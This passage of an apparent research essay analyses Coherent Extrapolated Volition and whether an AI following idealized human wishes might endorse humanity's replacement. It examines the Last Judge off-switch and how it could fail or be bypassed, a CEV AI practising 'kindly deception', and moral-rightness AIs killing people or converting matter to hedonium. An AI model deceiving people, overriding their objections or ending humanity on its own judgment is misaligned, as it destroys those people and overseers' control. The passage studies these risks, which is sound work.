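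At short distance, the AI would have much less reason to hesitate, because living people would accept replacement once someone explained it to them. But they would also need the AI much less, since they could make the choice themselves. Yudkowsky expects a similar shift over time, in which direct votes could take over from extrapolation as people grow wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then, he would rather the AI did not argue with us or even display its reasoning, because he thinks we should invent our own philosophies. This would be awkward if the whole case for replacement rested on facts that only the AI knew, because the AI would have to either leave people ignorant of those facts or act for reasons it had not told anyone.

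The AI might also be unreliable about those facts. If it modelled people in enough detail to predict them, the models might become conscious, so engineers might forbid it to create such models. Yudkowsky worries that this restriction could bias the extrapolation on moral questions such as what counts as a conscious simulation. Whether replacement would be wonderful or disastrous depends on the closely related question of which machines can feel.

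A voluntary phasing out would require less from the AI, which would only have to let people have fewer children. Yudkowsky guesses that we would want CEV to provide "emergency first aid" to civilization and leave the rest of our work to us. If 95 per cent of people freely stopped having human children, the AI would have no reason to interfere, and the strong wishes of the other 5 per cent would count against making them stop too. Humanity would shrink and might later grow again. Yudkowsky also hopes that an AI following CEV would change a few of the background rules of human life, and he gives ageing and death as an example of a rule he dislikes. If the AI abolished ageing, the generation that stopped having children would still be here, so humanity might not shrink by much.

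A rule that merely permitted individuals to become posthuman would be the easiest to pass, because it would exclude few futures and people would not have to agree on whether being posthuman was better. Where people disagree, as they do about pizza toppings, Arbital suggests that the AI should let them choose for themselves. Becoming posthuman might be a similar choice if it affected nobody else. But in Moravec's forecast, transformed humans and their rivals end up consuming the Earth. People who feared this would have a strong and easily understood objection, so the AI might allow the change only under certain conditions, such as a limit on the power anyone could gain from it.

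Some permissive rules would be horrifying. Yudkowsky imagines a rule that lets anyone with computing power use it as they please, even to create innocent conscious beings and torture them. The victims could not object because they would not exist yet, and the rule would harm none of the people whose wishes the AI counted, so a largely selfish humanity might accept it.

### When the rules become optional

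Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules on coherence and influence within two days of writing them, and left both versions in the text to show he was still working on the problem. He had been confusing the initial dynamic with a "Nice Place to Live", a good world that people might choose to live in afterwards. He decided the rules belonged to the Nice Place to Live, and might still appear in the initial dynamic only if they did not make it too hard for humanity to improve on what the programmers had built.

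He worried that a poor first procedure could last forever, because if every change needs a compromise, people also have to compromise about whether to stop compromising. He therefore wanted to let "a sufficiently strong win" rewrite the initial dynamic entirely.

In the invented case, the 60 per cent who mildly favour replacement would not have a strong win, but they could still get their way in two rounds. Suppose that in the first round, everyone except the 10 per cent who strongly oppose replacement agrees on two new principles: that people's most fully considered wishes should count in full, however hard it is to explain them now, and that the greater total should prevail. Someone could accept these reasonable-sounding principles without having replacement in mind. In the second round, the AI therefore stops discounting for distance, and replacement wins by 60 to 50, although nobody has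 changed their mind about replacement since the AI first declined to act on it.

Extrapolated people would presumably foresee this, and those undecided about replacement might refuse to support the new principles, but the AI's designers could not count on that. *Position* (2026), a paper about which values AI should follow, calls CEV "volitional all the way down", meaning that the test of a right answer is always what humanity would want. It proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes could not override. An AI following CEV alone would deceive people if it found that idealized humanity approved of some kindly deception, but the floor would prevent this. The floor would also prevent an AI from replacing people under false pretences, though not obviously from doing so openly and by lawful means.

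Yudkowsky saw a real possibility that CEV would go badly wrong, with a selfish 80 per cent of humanity voting to exclude the other 20 per cent or to make sure that they grew up selfish as well. A majority with that much power could presumably also vote to replace a minority that wanted to stay human. He refused to add a rule against such outcomes because he thought consulting humanity would be pointless if programmers adjusted the procedure until it gave the answer they liked. The only safeguard he allowed them was the power to reject the outcome or switch off the AI before the outcome took effect, perhaps through a Last Judge.

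In another passage, however, he says that he would not help people do certain things even if their extrapolated wishes agreed, and that a CEV could properly refuse to do them too. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design, because an AI whose goals come entirely from humanity's wishes has no other values on which to base a refusal. It could refuse to replace us only if humanity, on reflection, also wanted it to refuse such requests.

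### One-way steps and a bill of rights

Yudkowsky did not want the programmers to start with anything humanity could not undo, so he rejected giving each person an AI that followed their own extrapolated wishes. Humanity acting together could later decide to divide itself up like this, but once divided, it would have no common procedure for changing the arrangement. He calls this a one-way hatch, and says he would have started with individuals if the hatch had led the other way.

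Replacement that ended in terminal extinction would be an even clearer one-way step, unless the successors chose to recreate us. The reason for avoiding such steps is that people may be mistaken, and it applies strongly here. But Yudkowsky's principle limits only what the programmers may build in at the start. If they made the ban on replacement permanent, they would be taking a one-way step themselves. For humanity's later decisions, he offers only the advice to take things very slowly.

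CEV is also supposed to correct its own mistakes. The AI looks ahead for outcomes that people will come to regret, and "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". This safeguard would work well against a cruel institution that its victims or their descendants would one day condemn, but badly against terminal extinction, since the AI would find no humans left to object, only successors who were probably glad to exist. To keep the safeguard, the AI would have to ask what humans would have said if they had lived alongside their successors long enough to judge them.

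Yudkowsky guessed that whatever procedure humanity chose to come after CEV would contain a bill of rights against the worst outcomes. People might even make those rights bind every later procedure forever, even if they changed their minds. But he would not write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic, because if he listed ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong. If he included a right to a human future, it might be one of those mistakes.

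How much a bill of rights protected humanity would depend on when people wrote it. If they wrote it early, while they were still much like us, they would very likely include a right to keep having human children that their more distant selves could not take away. If they wrote it after they had come to favour replacement, they might leave that right out and protect the successors instead. The early version would be safer for humanity, but it could make a moral error permanent. Yudkowsky also imagines people preferring to destroy themselves rather than let their descendants do certain terrible things, so he does not assume that they would put survival first.

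### Who is counted?

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates. In CEV, it consists of all living humans, including babies and members of remote tribes who have never heard of AI. It excludes the dead, other animals, future people and the minds that might succeed us. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated majority decide whether to admit anyone else, such as chimpanzees, in a later round.

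Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, if it is right to include them, extrapolated humans will work this out and do it, whereas programmers who included them from the start might make an error permanent. Second, extrapolated animals might want dreadful things, such as to rule over other suffering animals as god-emperors. Third, leaving them out helps keep the peace, because other people might think it unfair if the programmers settled the matter in advance, and people who care about animals can use some of their own influence to protect them. Living humans are also a Schelling point, an obvious choice on which people can agree without negotiating. The dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, cannot complain about being left out, and the living can include them if they think it would be fair.

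Unbuilt minds, like babies, can't object to being left out of CEV. But by the time anyone could run CEV, conscious AIs might already exist that could protest, help with the project or obstruct it. If the aim is to avoid a fight, they would have a better claim to a vote than a baby has. Arbital argues for including babies and remote tribes because ignoring powerless people would be unkind, and because they will live in the future created by the AI running CEV. The second reason would also apply to a successor, if people decided to create it.

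That condition is the best reason for not counting successors who do not exist yet. In the invented example about Shiller's argument, the living choose between human descendants and a much larger population of artificial beings. If the AI counted the possible descendants, they would presumably favour their own existence, and if it counted the possible machines, ten times as many votes would go to the opposite choice. The engineers would then be determining the answer by deciding whom to count. Living humans, by contrast, exist whichever future they choose.

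One reader of the Arbital page found this choice less obvious than the page suggests and listed alternatives, including giving weight to everyone who has ever lived, to the people who would have existed in future generations, or to the living in proportion to their present influence. The reader also pointed out that equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, who might not cooperate on those terms.

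Moret objects more directly in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, comparing CEV with two schemes that almost nobody would accept, one that extrapolates only the chief executive of the company that built the AI and one that extrapolates only men. Perhaps men who reflected for long enough would care about women as much as about themselves, but women would be unwise to rely on that. Animals and digital minds have even more reason for concern, since humans have inflicted immense suffering on farm animals for the sake of taste. We might be wrong to include them, but Moret argues that a real chance that a being can suffer is enough reason to include it, because excluding it may harm it.

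Moret would extrapolate the volition of every sentient being that exists at the time, and add new beings as they come into existence. He warns against counting beings who would exist only after the AI acts, because the AI could then create vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes, satisfy them, and ignore everyone else. Under his scheme, the beings already included decide whether to create new minds, knowing that the new minds' wishes will count too. This prevents the AI from creating minds to change the result in its favor, but it does not guarantee humans lasting influence. If they agreed to create a million digital minds, and the number doubled every year, there would be about 8 billion after thirteen years, roughly as many as there are people today.

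The majority need not always prevail, since strong wishes count for more than weak ones. Arbital uses this to reassure vegans that a small group with strong objections should be able to prevent people from hurting animals, because most people would gain very little from doing so in a world with superintelligence. A small group could protect conscious machines in the same way, even if the machines' own wishes were not counted.

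But the power of small groups can be dangerous. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a problem with a version of Bostrom's parliament in which a person chosen at random becomes dictator if the members fail to agree. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the rest, failing to agree would then be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than having no future. They might therefore give the 1 per cent everything they asked for in return for a promise not to create the hell. A small group that wanted humanity gone could strike a similar bargain if it cared about that more than anything else. Yudkowsky now agrees that nobody should use this fallback.

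CEV's defenders can fairly say that counting only humans' wishes does not require the AI to favour humans. If humanity cared about machines after reflection, the AI would take them into account, and humanity could also give them votes. Moret is right that this makes the machines' protection depend on human goodwill. But giving them votes could affect whether humanity survives. Suppose extrapolated people rejected replacement in the first round but agreed to give every conscious machine a vote because that seemed fair. If the machines then multiplied and a strong enough majority favoured replacement in a later round, the machines could replace humanity even though most living people, on reflection, had only wanted to treat them as equals.

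## Should anyone be able to overrule the verdict?

Whoever the AI counts, its verdict might horrify the engineers who built it. If it reported that humanity would endorse its own replacement, the reason might be that people who had thought for longer than anyone alive had outgrown an attachment we cannot see past, or that the engineers had made a mistake. The report could be the same in either case, so the engineers would have to decide beforehand whether anybody could reject it.

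### The veto of the past

Yudkowsky asks whether the past should "have a veto over the future". He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000. They would have objected to interracial marriage, and some would have seen the end of slavery as federal law forcing a few white people's philosophical opinion on every state. He also imagines them watching scantily dressed dancers on MTV. One of them might well have cancelled the year 2000 if he could.

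If even a good future is sure to horrify us, as Yudkowsky thinks, our horror is weak evidence that a future is bad, because we would recoil from good and bad futures alike. Dale and Saad also argue, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, that anyone who wants to align AI must take seriously the possibility that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that makes them unreliable. Horror at the end of our species is an obvious candidate, since evolution would probably have made us care about our descendants whether or not human extinction was bad. But evolution also gave us our sympathy for creatures in pain, which is behind much of the case for happier successors, so this doubt affects both sides.

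The comparison with 1800 is also less close than it looks. The changes that would have shocked those Americans mostly gave more people a say in how they lived. A visitor from 1800 could have talked to his own great-great-grandchildren and perhaps been persuaded. If he had found no people there, he would have had better reason to think something had gone wrong.

Yudkowsky also argues for a check. His general rule is to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". Parts that work well separately may fail together, so he would not irrevocably start an AI until its programmers had verified that it was significantly better than they were at checking whether such an AI works.

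Arbital shows how these two pieces of advice conflict. Suppose the ancient Greeks write a CEV program and look at the result before running it. They are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle, and they are tempted to change it. If they instead refuse to look, to avoid that temptation, they miss a fault they would have spotted at once, and it turns their world into paperclips.

### How much a shocking verdict should shake the engineers

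To see how worried the engineers should be, suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that their procedure is broken. They guess that a sound procedure would endorse replacement 5 per cent of the time, and that a broken one would do so 30 per cent of the time, because many kinds of mistake lead to a future without people.

Now imagine a thousand such projects. In 200 of them the procedure is broken, and 60 of those endorse replacement. In the other 800 it is sound, and 40 of those endorse replacement. So only 40 of the 100 replacement verdicts come from sound procedures:

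P(sound | replacement) = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.04 / 0.10 = 40 per cent

Engineers who were 80 per cent confident in their work before they read the report should be only 40 per cent confident afterwards. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Chance the procedure is broken | A broken one endorses replacement | A sound one endorses replacement | Chance it is sound, given a replacement verdict |
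|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| 5% | 30% | 5% | 76% |
| 50% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 30% | 20% | 73% |
| 20% | 30% | 1% | 12% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 80% |

In the last row, the verdict is no evidence of whether the AI is broken, because broken and sound procedures are equally likely to give it. The fourth and fifth rows are more troubling, because a successionist and an opponent could both reason correctly from the report and still disagree. The successionist, who thinks a sound procedure has a 20 per cent chance of endorsing replacement, would still be fairly confident in the AI after reading the report. The opponent, who puts that chance at 1 per cent, would conclude that the AI was almost certainly broken.

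A second team could check the verdict by building its own procedure. If that procedure had the same chances of success and also endorsed replacement, the probability that humanity would want replacement on reflection would rise from 43 per cent to about 92 per cent. (The first figure is slightly above 40 because a broken procedure is sometimes right by luck.) But the probability would rise this much only if the teams made their mistakes independently, and they would probably have read the same papers. Thomas Cederborg, who found the flaw in the parliament with a random dictator, points out that nobody noticed it for more than a decade. If both teams had copied a flaw like that, the second verdict would add no evidence.

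How sure the engineers need to be depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. They could act on a broken verdict, with a loss of *L*, or hold back when the verdict was sound, with a loss of *D*. They should act only when the chance that the procedure is sound is greater than *L*/(*L* + *D*). For a verdict in favour of a new kind of school, *L* might be small, since people could go back to the old schools after a few bad years, and a 40 per cent chance might be enough.

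For replacement, *D* would be only the harm from a delay, while *L* would be the harm from a mistaken extinction, which nobody could undo. If the extinction would be 99 times as bad as the delay, the engineers should be more than 99 per cent sure. With the other guesses unchanged, they could be that sure after a replacement verdict only if they had started out putting the chance of a broken procedure below about one in 600. Few programmers would claim such a low chance of failure for anything new and complicated. A successionist could reply that delay is much worse than this, because it postpones a vast number of happy lives. But even if mistaken extinction were only three times as bad as delay, the engineers would need to be 75 per cent sure.

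### The Last Judge

The simplest check is to let someone look at the outcome first. Yudkowsky suggests that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the extrapolated outcome. The Judge would return a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop, and could not request changes.

Arbital says the answer should be this short because programmers who learned what the Judge disliked could adjust the program until it gave them the future they wanted. If the answer is 0, they should learn nothing else. Arbital suggests putting the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. This would keep the Judge's objections secret, but it would also give the Judge a strong motive to answer 1, especially if the verdict was to phase humanity out slowly and let everyone now alive finish their lives in comfort.

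Yudkowsky illustrates how hard the Judge's job could be by imagining an AI that follows each baby's own extrapolated wishes. A six-month-old has no wish to become a human adult, so the AI might help it grow into a superintelligent infant. The Judge would see weeping parents, read wise justifications from moral philosophers, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky thinks it would be wrong to do this to babies but admits he could be mistaken.

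A replacement verdict would be like this on a larger scale, since the Judge would see the end of human children and read excellent reasons for it. The Judge's character might decide the outcome. Someone tolerant enough to accept any strange future might accept one without humans, while appointing someone who could never accept it would amount to banning replacement. Whoever appointed the Judge would therefore have a lot of influence over the answer. A verdict might also combine replacement with things everyone wants, such as an end to disease, and a 0 would reject those too.

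Still, a good Judge could make a large difference. Suppose the Judge rejects half of the sound replacement verdicts and 90 per cent of the broken ones, perhaps because the promised successors turn out to be dull or unhappy. In the invented example, 20 of the 40 sound verdicts and 6 of the 60 broken ones would get through. A replacement verdict the Judge approved would then have a 77 per cent chance of coming from a sound procedure.

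The Judge would also have to look far enough ahead. The initial dynamic can rewrite itself, so it might first change the rules in a way that seems harmless but leads to humanity's replacement several rounds later. A Judge who saw only the first step would approve it.

### A judge who shares the mistake

An ordinary Judge might be as narrow-minded about our future as an American of 1800 would have been about our present. Engineers could try to avoid this by extrapolating the Judge too, so that a wiser version of someone they trust holds the off switch. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (Cederborg, 2023) explains why they should not rely on this.

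He imagines that the engineers extrapolate a man called Steve but misunderstand what kind of thing a human mind is. They get a different kind of mind, built from the details of Steve's neurons, instead of a wiser Steve. This mind is clever enough to see exactly what has happened, but it also knows that it did not come from a human being, and it feels so uneasy about blocking a human project that it approves the launch. The real Steve does not object either, because he has not seen the fault. If he had, he would never have joined the project. The engineers cannot count on the AI to object, because the faulty procedure defines its goal.

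The story is contrived, and Cederborg offers it as only one of many ways such a check could fail. But a more ordinary version could easily happen when the question is whether humanity should be replaced. If the extrapolation makes people so detached that they stop caring whether humanity survives, it will probably do the same to the Judge. Suppose the Judge in the invented example could not tell broken verdicts from sound ones and approved half of each. It would let through 30 broken verdicts and 20 sound ones, so the chance that an approved verdict was sound would still be 40 per cent, although the engineers might feel much safer.

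Requiring the extrapolated Judge to approve of the method that produced him could make things worse. Cederborg describes a mind called Dave that approves of any method as long as the result is Dave. The requirement favours minds like Dave and tends to exclude anyone who understands what is wrong with the method. If the AI's goal relies on the same faulty assumption as the method, the engineers will have excluded the people who could have warned them.

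The switch might also simply not work, or reckless people might remove it because they are sure they are right. Even sensible people might bypass it if the Judge kept saying no while a rival team prepared to launch something dreadful, since they might reasonably guess that the switch was faulty. Cederborg does not oppose having a Judge. He compares one to a seatbelt, which is useful to a sane driver but dangerous to a driver who thinks it makes crashes harmless.

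His argument is weaker against an ordinary Steve who sees the outcome for himself. Steve might never find the false belief about human minds, but he could still notice that the future had no people in it. An unimproved human may be the more reliable judge, at least for detecting replacement. But he would notice it just as readily if the verdict were right.

### Stopping without steering

Yudkowsky allows the programmers very little power. They must not adjust a running CEV, which he would regard as taking over the world. But they may always refuse to take part, so they can shut the AI down, vote on whether to do so, or leave that decision to the Last Judge. He thinks stopping leaves humanity no worse off, although this would not be true if a more careless project were about to finish. Eventually, the programmers must also cease to have any special role.

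If the programmers can stop the procedure, change it and start again, they can steer the outcome. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts. Choosing one of three options conveys about 1.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 3), which he considers a tolerable amount of influence over the future. He would be extremely reluctant to allow sixteen attempts.

Arbital gives another reason to keep the number of attempts small. A team that needed a dozen attempts would have a bad method for producing procedures, and the one that finally passed would probably still have flaws, all of them hidden. Suppose that 80 per cent of a team's procedures have obvious flaws, 15 per cent have only hidden flaws and 5 per cent are sound. If the team keeps trying until it finds one with no obvious flaws, that procedure has only a one in four chance of being sound.

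For replacement, however, three attempts may already be too many. Whether humanity should give way is a yes-or-no question, so one bit is enough to answer it. If half of all plausible procedures endorsed replacement, a team that wanted a rejection would have a seven in eight chance of getting one within three attempts. Successionists could get an endorsement just as easily. The limit protects an answer better when most procedures agree on it. If nine in ten endorsed replacement, the team would have a 27 per cent chance of getting a rejection within three attempts, but an 81 per cent chance within sixteen.

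Later attempts might not turn out better for humanity, either. Yudkowsky suggests that after a failure the programmers might extrapolate from an idealized generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or from an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He was thinking of a failure caused by selfishness, but if compassion for machines had produced the first verdict, nicer people might endorse replacement more firmly.

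### A vote for the contributors

Arbital proposes a more elaborate check, a three-stage veto for the people who built or paid for the AI. It is meant for a case in which 90 per cent of humanity, even after reflection, would be happy to create artificial people and hurt them. Those who built or paid for the AI might then feel they had been foolish to share control of it.

First, the AI extrapolates everyone on Earth. If any of the simulated people worry that somebody will check their decision, the AI deletes that worry so that the check cannot influence what they want. It then extrapolates only the contributors, giving more weight to those who contributed more, and lets them vote for or against the result but not change its details. They may vote against it only if they decide it is too horrible to allow, not merely because they hope for something better next time. If they approve, the AI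 carries it out.

If they reject it, the AI moves to the second stage and extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's thinking that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if given unchecked power. Arbital describes this as poetic justice, because anyone who thinks it is fine to disregard others can hardly complain about being disregarded. The contributors then vote on the new result. If they reject this too, the AI shuts down safely in the third stage, and everyone thinks again.

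This would protect conscious machines from callous humans, but it might do little to protect humans from a replacement verdict. The second stage removes callous people, and many who favour replacement do so out of concern for other minds. Suppose 60 people in 100 favour it and 40 oppose it, and the AI discards 10 of the supporters and 20 of the opponents as callous. Support would rise from 60 per cent to 71 per cent. The filter would work better against violent displacement, since anyone willing to force it on others would be among the first removed.

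The contributors are also an odd choice of guardian. People who build advanced AI may be more sympathetic to succession than the public is, and opponents of succession would not want them to have the deciding vote. More seriously, the AI extrapolates the contributors by the same method as everyone else. If the method wrongly makes people indifferent to humanity's survival, it will make the contributors indifferent too, and they will approve succession.

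One of Arbital's arguments for the third stage could help humanity, though. Arbital argues that fairness doesn't oblige the contributors to run a result they hate, because "our own power may not be used against us". Living people as a whole could say the same about an AI that their work and money had made possible, but only if somebody asked them as they are now.

### A ban on extinction

The engineers could avoid all this by writing in a rule that the AI must never let humanity die out. Yudkowsky rejects fixed rights of this kind, partly because he expects to get some of them wrong. When a questioner worried that CEV left certain rights to a majority vote, he answered that the AI can find out which rights are inalienable only by asking people. If most of humanity, after reflection, did not recognize a right, a programmer who wrote it in anyway would be ruling over them. Yudkowsky would not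 want terrorists to write their own inalienable principles into an AI, so he thinks he should not write in his.

A ban on extinction would also be hard to write. If everyone freely stopped having children, an AI with orders to prevent extinction would have to force people to have them or grow babies in a laboratory. The programmers would also need to define "human". A definition based on our present DNA might forbid cures for inherited diseases, while a looser one might include a machine that imitates human behavior.

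A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. It would forbid the AI to replace people unless living people agreed, whatever their idealized selves said. This would leave the decision with humanity and determine only whom the AI had to ask. Yudkowsky could reply that this is also a choice, since he says that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." But if every design involves such a choice, making one cannot by itself count as taking over the world.

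### Why actual consent might be needed

The argument for asking living people is that hypothetical agreement can't replace actual agreement. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would probably want it. But if the patient is awake, understands the operation and refuses, the surgeon may not go ahead on the grounds that a wiser version of her would have said yes. Living people are like the patient who is awake, because an AI could ask them whether they agree to humanity's replacement.

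Parts of Yudkowsky's text support this. He would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred was protesting. He also says that a CEV has "no moral authority". It would be something people made that reflected humanity "in an odd but useful way", and he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it. If he is right, it is hard to see how its verdict could entitle anyone to end humanity over the objections of living people.

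But he replies that letting a genie carry out Fred's fatal wish after Fred had refused to hear the warning would be little better than shooting Fred. A consent requirement would also apply when the verdict was right. He also doubts that people should always be safe from effects they have not agreed to. He once thought they should, but came to believe that much of human nature, including some of the good in it, would disappear if nobody could affect anyone else without permission.

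These replies are good reasons for letting an AI prevent some disasters without asking, but they give much less support to letting it cause what most people would consider the greatest disaster of all. Overruling Fred keeps him alive, so he can still object afterward.

The requirement also has limits. Freeing slaves did not require their owners' consent, and if conscious machines existed, freeing them would not require their owners' consent either. Humans can reasonably claim a veto over losing their lives, homes or the chance to have children, but not over losing the power to mistreat others. A handover of power would need closer examination because it might involve both kinds of loss at once.

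It is also unclear how eight billion people could consent. If the AI needed everybody's agreement, one person could block the replacement for everyone else. If it needed only a majority, it could replace the minority against their will. A vote taken today could not bind people born in a century, so somebody would have to ask again. The AI would also have to get people's agreement without manipulating them, which would be difficult if it argued much better than they did.

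### Influence over what is done to oneself

Cederborg's own proposal avoids a single vote. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he argues that any AI that serves a group endangers its members, because each of them has only one voice among billions, even about what happens to them. He thinks this applies equally to every version of CEV and to an AI that follows majority votes, as Elon Musk once recommended. A reader suggests in a comment that the kind of bargain that could give 1 per cent of people everything they asked for could also arise among five people dividing up cake and spanking, if one of them is a sadist.

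Under Cederborg's rule, the AI would count a preference about Steve only if it expressed concern for his well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The sadist would lose his bargaining power, since nobody else would approve of his wishes. The same rule would apply to everyone. Cederborg presents this as the starting point for a large range of designs, and elsewhere he says that giving people influence over which preferences about them count is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

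Applied to replacement, the rule would give a lot of protection to people who wanted to stay. Suppose Steve hopes to live a long life and have human grandchildren. Other people's wish that he make way for better minds is a preference about him that he would not approve of, so the AI would ignore it even if 97 per cent of humanity shared it. People could still leave their own property to machines.

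But if the Steve who has to approve is an extrapolated one, an error in the extrapolation could result in a mistaken approval on his behalf. If Steve has to approve as he is now, Cederborg's rule becomes a form of actual consent, where each person has a say over their own life instead of a share in a vote over everyone's.

The first half of the rule leaves a larger gap. An idealized advisor might pity ordinary people so much that it thought them better off dead. Its wish for their deaths would express concern for their well-being, so the AI would count that wish without asking them. The engineers could close this gap by requiring Steve's approval for anything irreversible, whatever the motive. They would then need an exception for babies, who cannot give approval but still need others to make lasting decisions for them.

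Some preferences are not about any living person. A wish that machines should have every other star is not obviously about Steve, and neither is a wish that no humans should exist in a thousand years. The AI could count both wishes, but it still could not stop Steve from having children if he wanted them. If it treated his children the same way when they grew up, humanity would die out only when hardly anyone in a generation wanted human children.

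## Would another way of setting an AI's values handle this better?

Vetoes and rules about consent limit what an AI may do with humanity's idealized wishes. Engineers could instead give the AI a different aim, or put off choosing one. Any of these alternatives might still end in humanity's replacement, so engineers would need to know when each would and whether people could reverse it.

### An AI that does what is right

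In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers a proposal he calls moral rightness, in which an AI's goal is to do what is morally right. Its programmers would not have to know what that is. Philosophers have disagreed about it since antiquity, but a machine much cleverer than they are might work it out.

It has some advantages over CEV. The engineers would not have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate or how much agreement was enough, and the AI would act well even if humanity's idealized wishes were odious. Bostrom compares human goodness to a precious metal and says that even after CEV had refined the ore, the main product might be "toxic sludge". If the AI found that there were no moral truths, it could follow CEV instead or shut itself down.

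An AI with this goal would replace humanity whenever morality required it. Bostrom's example is hedonistic consequentialism, a version of the total view on which an action is right only if no alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. If this theory were true, the AI might turn all the matter it could reach into what he calls hedonium, computers that do nothing but generate pleasant experiences. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die and lose the much longer and richer lives that a friendly superintelligence could have given us.

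Hedonium might pass only one of the tests proposed for a worthy successor, the test of happiness. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, raises the bleaker possibility that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, and that evolution has deluded those of us who think we are happy. The highest achievable total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, and an AI that wanted to maximize that total would try to bring about final extinction by killing everything that could feel.

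D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI given a morality of duties might be no safer than a utilitarian one. Many philosophers who believe in such duties think that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. But anyone who creates a person helps to cause all the pain in that person's life, as well as all the pleasure. If a harm counts ten times as much as an equal benefit, it would be wrong to create someone who would have five times as much pleasure as pain, even though that person would be glad to be alive. An AI that reasoned like this could conclude that nearly all parents do wrong by having children.

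The AI might still leave people alone, since many philosophers think a duty not to harm forbids us to cause harm ourselves but doesn't require us to stop others from causing it. D'Alessandro answers that the AI might expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to help create enormous numbers of new minds. If it had a duty to minimize its own future wrongs, it might painlessly kill 10 billion people now to avoid helping to create 10²³ later. Most people would take this as proof that something was wrong with the theory, but D'Alessandro worries that we can't rely on an AI to do the same.

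Adding an absolute rule against killing would not easily fix this. Nearly every action has some tiny chance of causing a death, so an AI forbidden to take that chance could do almost nothing. If the engineers allowed risks below some level, they would have to choose that level and tell the AI what to do when every option exceeded it.

D'Alessandro argues for putting safety before morality partly because people could relax a safety measure later but could not undo an extinction that an AI of this kind caused by mistake. The engineers would also have to be sure of four things: that they had chosen the right principles, that the AI had really adopted them, that it applied them correctly, and that it made good approximations where it could not apply them exactly. If they were 95 per cent sure of each, and the four were independent, they should be only about 81 per cent sure of them all.

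A successionist could say that these are only doubts about whether the AI has found the truth, and that if it has, we have no ground for complaint. D'Alessandro disagrees. He borrows an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, in which a student could stay at home to support her struggling family or go to a distant college that matters greatly to her plans. Dorsey thinks morality favours staying but that she could still reasonably go. Humanity might likewise have good reasons to continue even if it would be morally better to let itself be replaced. However, many philosophers would deny that anything can outweigh morality, and the student's family loses much less than the inhabitants of whole galaxies would.

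### Morality as a limit

Bostrom also considers a less demanding goal, which he calls moral permissibility. The AI would follow humanity's CEV, but only as far as morality allows. It would shut down if there were no objective morality, or if people had acted wrongly in creating the AI.

This could protect humanity from its own idealized wishes. If humanity favoured replacement on reflection but replacement was morally wrong, the AI would refuse. But how much this protected people would depend on which moral theory is true. If morality consists of a few basic prohibitions, the AI would have many permissible options and would choose among them according to humanity's wishes. If the only permissible action is the one with the best consequences, those wishes would make almost no difference, and the AI would make hedonium just as it would under moral rightness. Bostrom finds a similar danger in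 telling the AI to do whatever we had most reason to ask of it, since some philosophers think we always have most reason to do what is morally best.

He therefore suggests a compromise in which we could let the AI turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but keep a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, for humans, other animals and whatever they chose to become. A hundred billion galaxies would still become hedonium, so the preserve would reduce the total pleasure by about one part in a hundred billion. Bostrom would be inclined to choose this. He accepts that this choice does not give morality absolute priority, but thinks it is "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

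Haggstrom disagrees. The other galaxies would be full of hedonium whichever option Bostrom chose, so Bostrom would be deciding only what happens in ours. He might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings in the Milky Way over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, so for each being in the preserve, 10²¹ others would never exist. Haggstrom thinks this would dwarf every immoral act in the history of our planet. Pointing to the other galaxies would not excuse it, just as a murderer could not excuse himself by pointing out that more than seven billion people were still alive. Haggstrom would also prefer to keep the Milky Way, but he denies that people who prefer this can claim to be giving morality great weight.

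*Superintelligence 24* (Katja Grace, 2015) opened a reading group's discussion of this chapter, and one member was shocked by Haggstrom's objection. It seemed inhuman to him to deny a single galaxy to people who had brought about more good than anyone had ever imagined. He added that the universe might be infinite, so a finite number of extra happy beings would make no difference to the total. Another member pointed out that no finite action would matter in that case, so the argument would excuse murder as well as reserving a galaxy for those people.

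The same reader argued, more convincingly, that people may be more likely to build such an AI well if they know they will keep something. Haggstrom imagines one person typing in the last line of code with the whole universe at his disposal. In practice, other people could obstruct a project that was going to kill them, so a utilitarian who refused them the Milky Way might lose the other hundred billion galaxies too. But an AI with either of Bostrom's goals would keep the preserve only if it judged this permissible. To guarantee it, the engineers would have to write it in as an exception to morality.

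### The long reflection

Perhaps nobody should choose yet. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. In Ord's plan, quoted in *What is existential security*, humanity first brings the risk of catastrophe down to a lasting low level, then reflects, and then sets out to achieve its potential. During the reflection, according to *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, people would slow or postpone major changes to technology and society while they improved their understanding of ethics. *Long reflection* gathers estimates of how long this might take, from thousands of years to a million or more.

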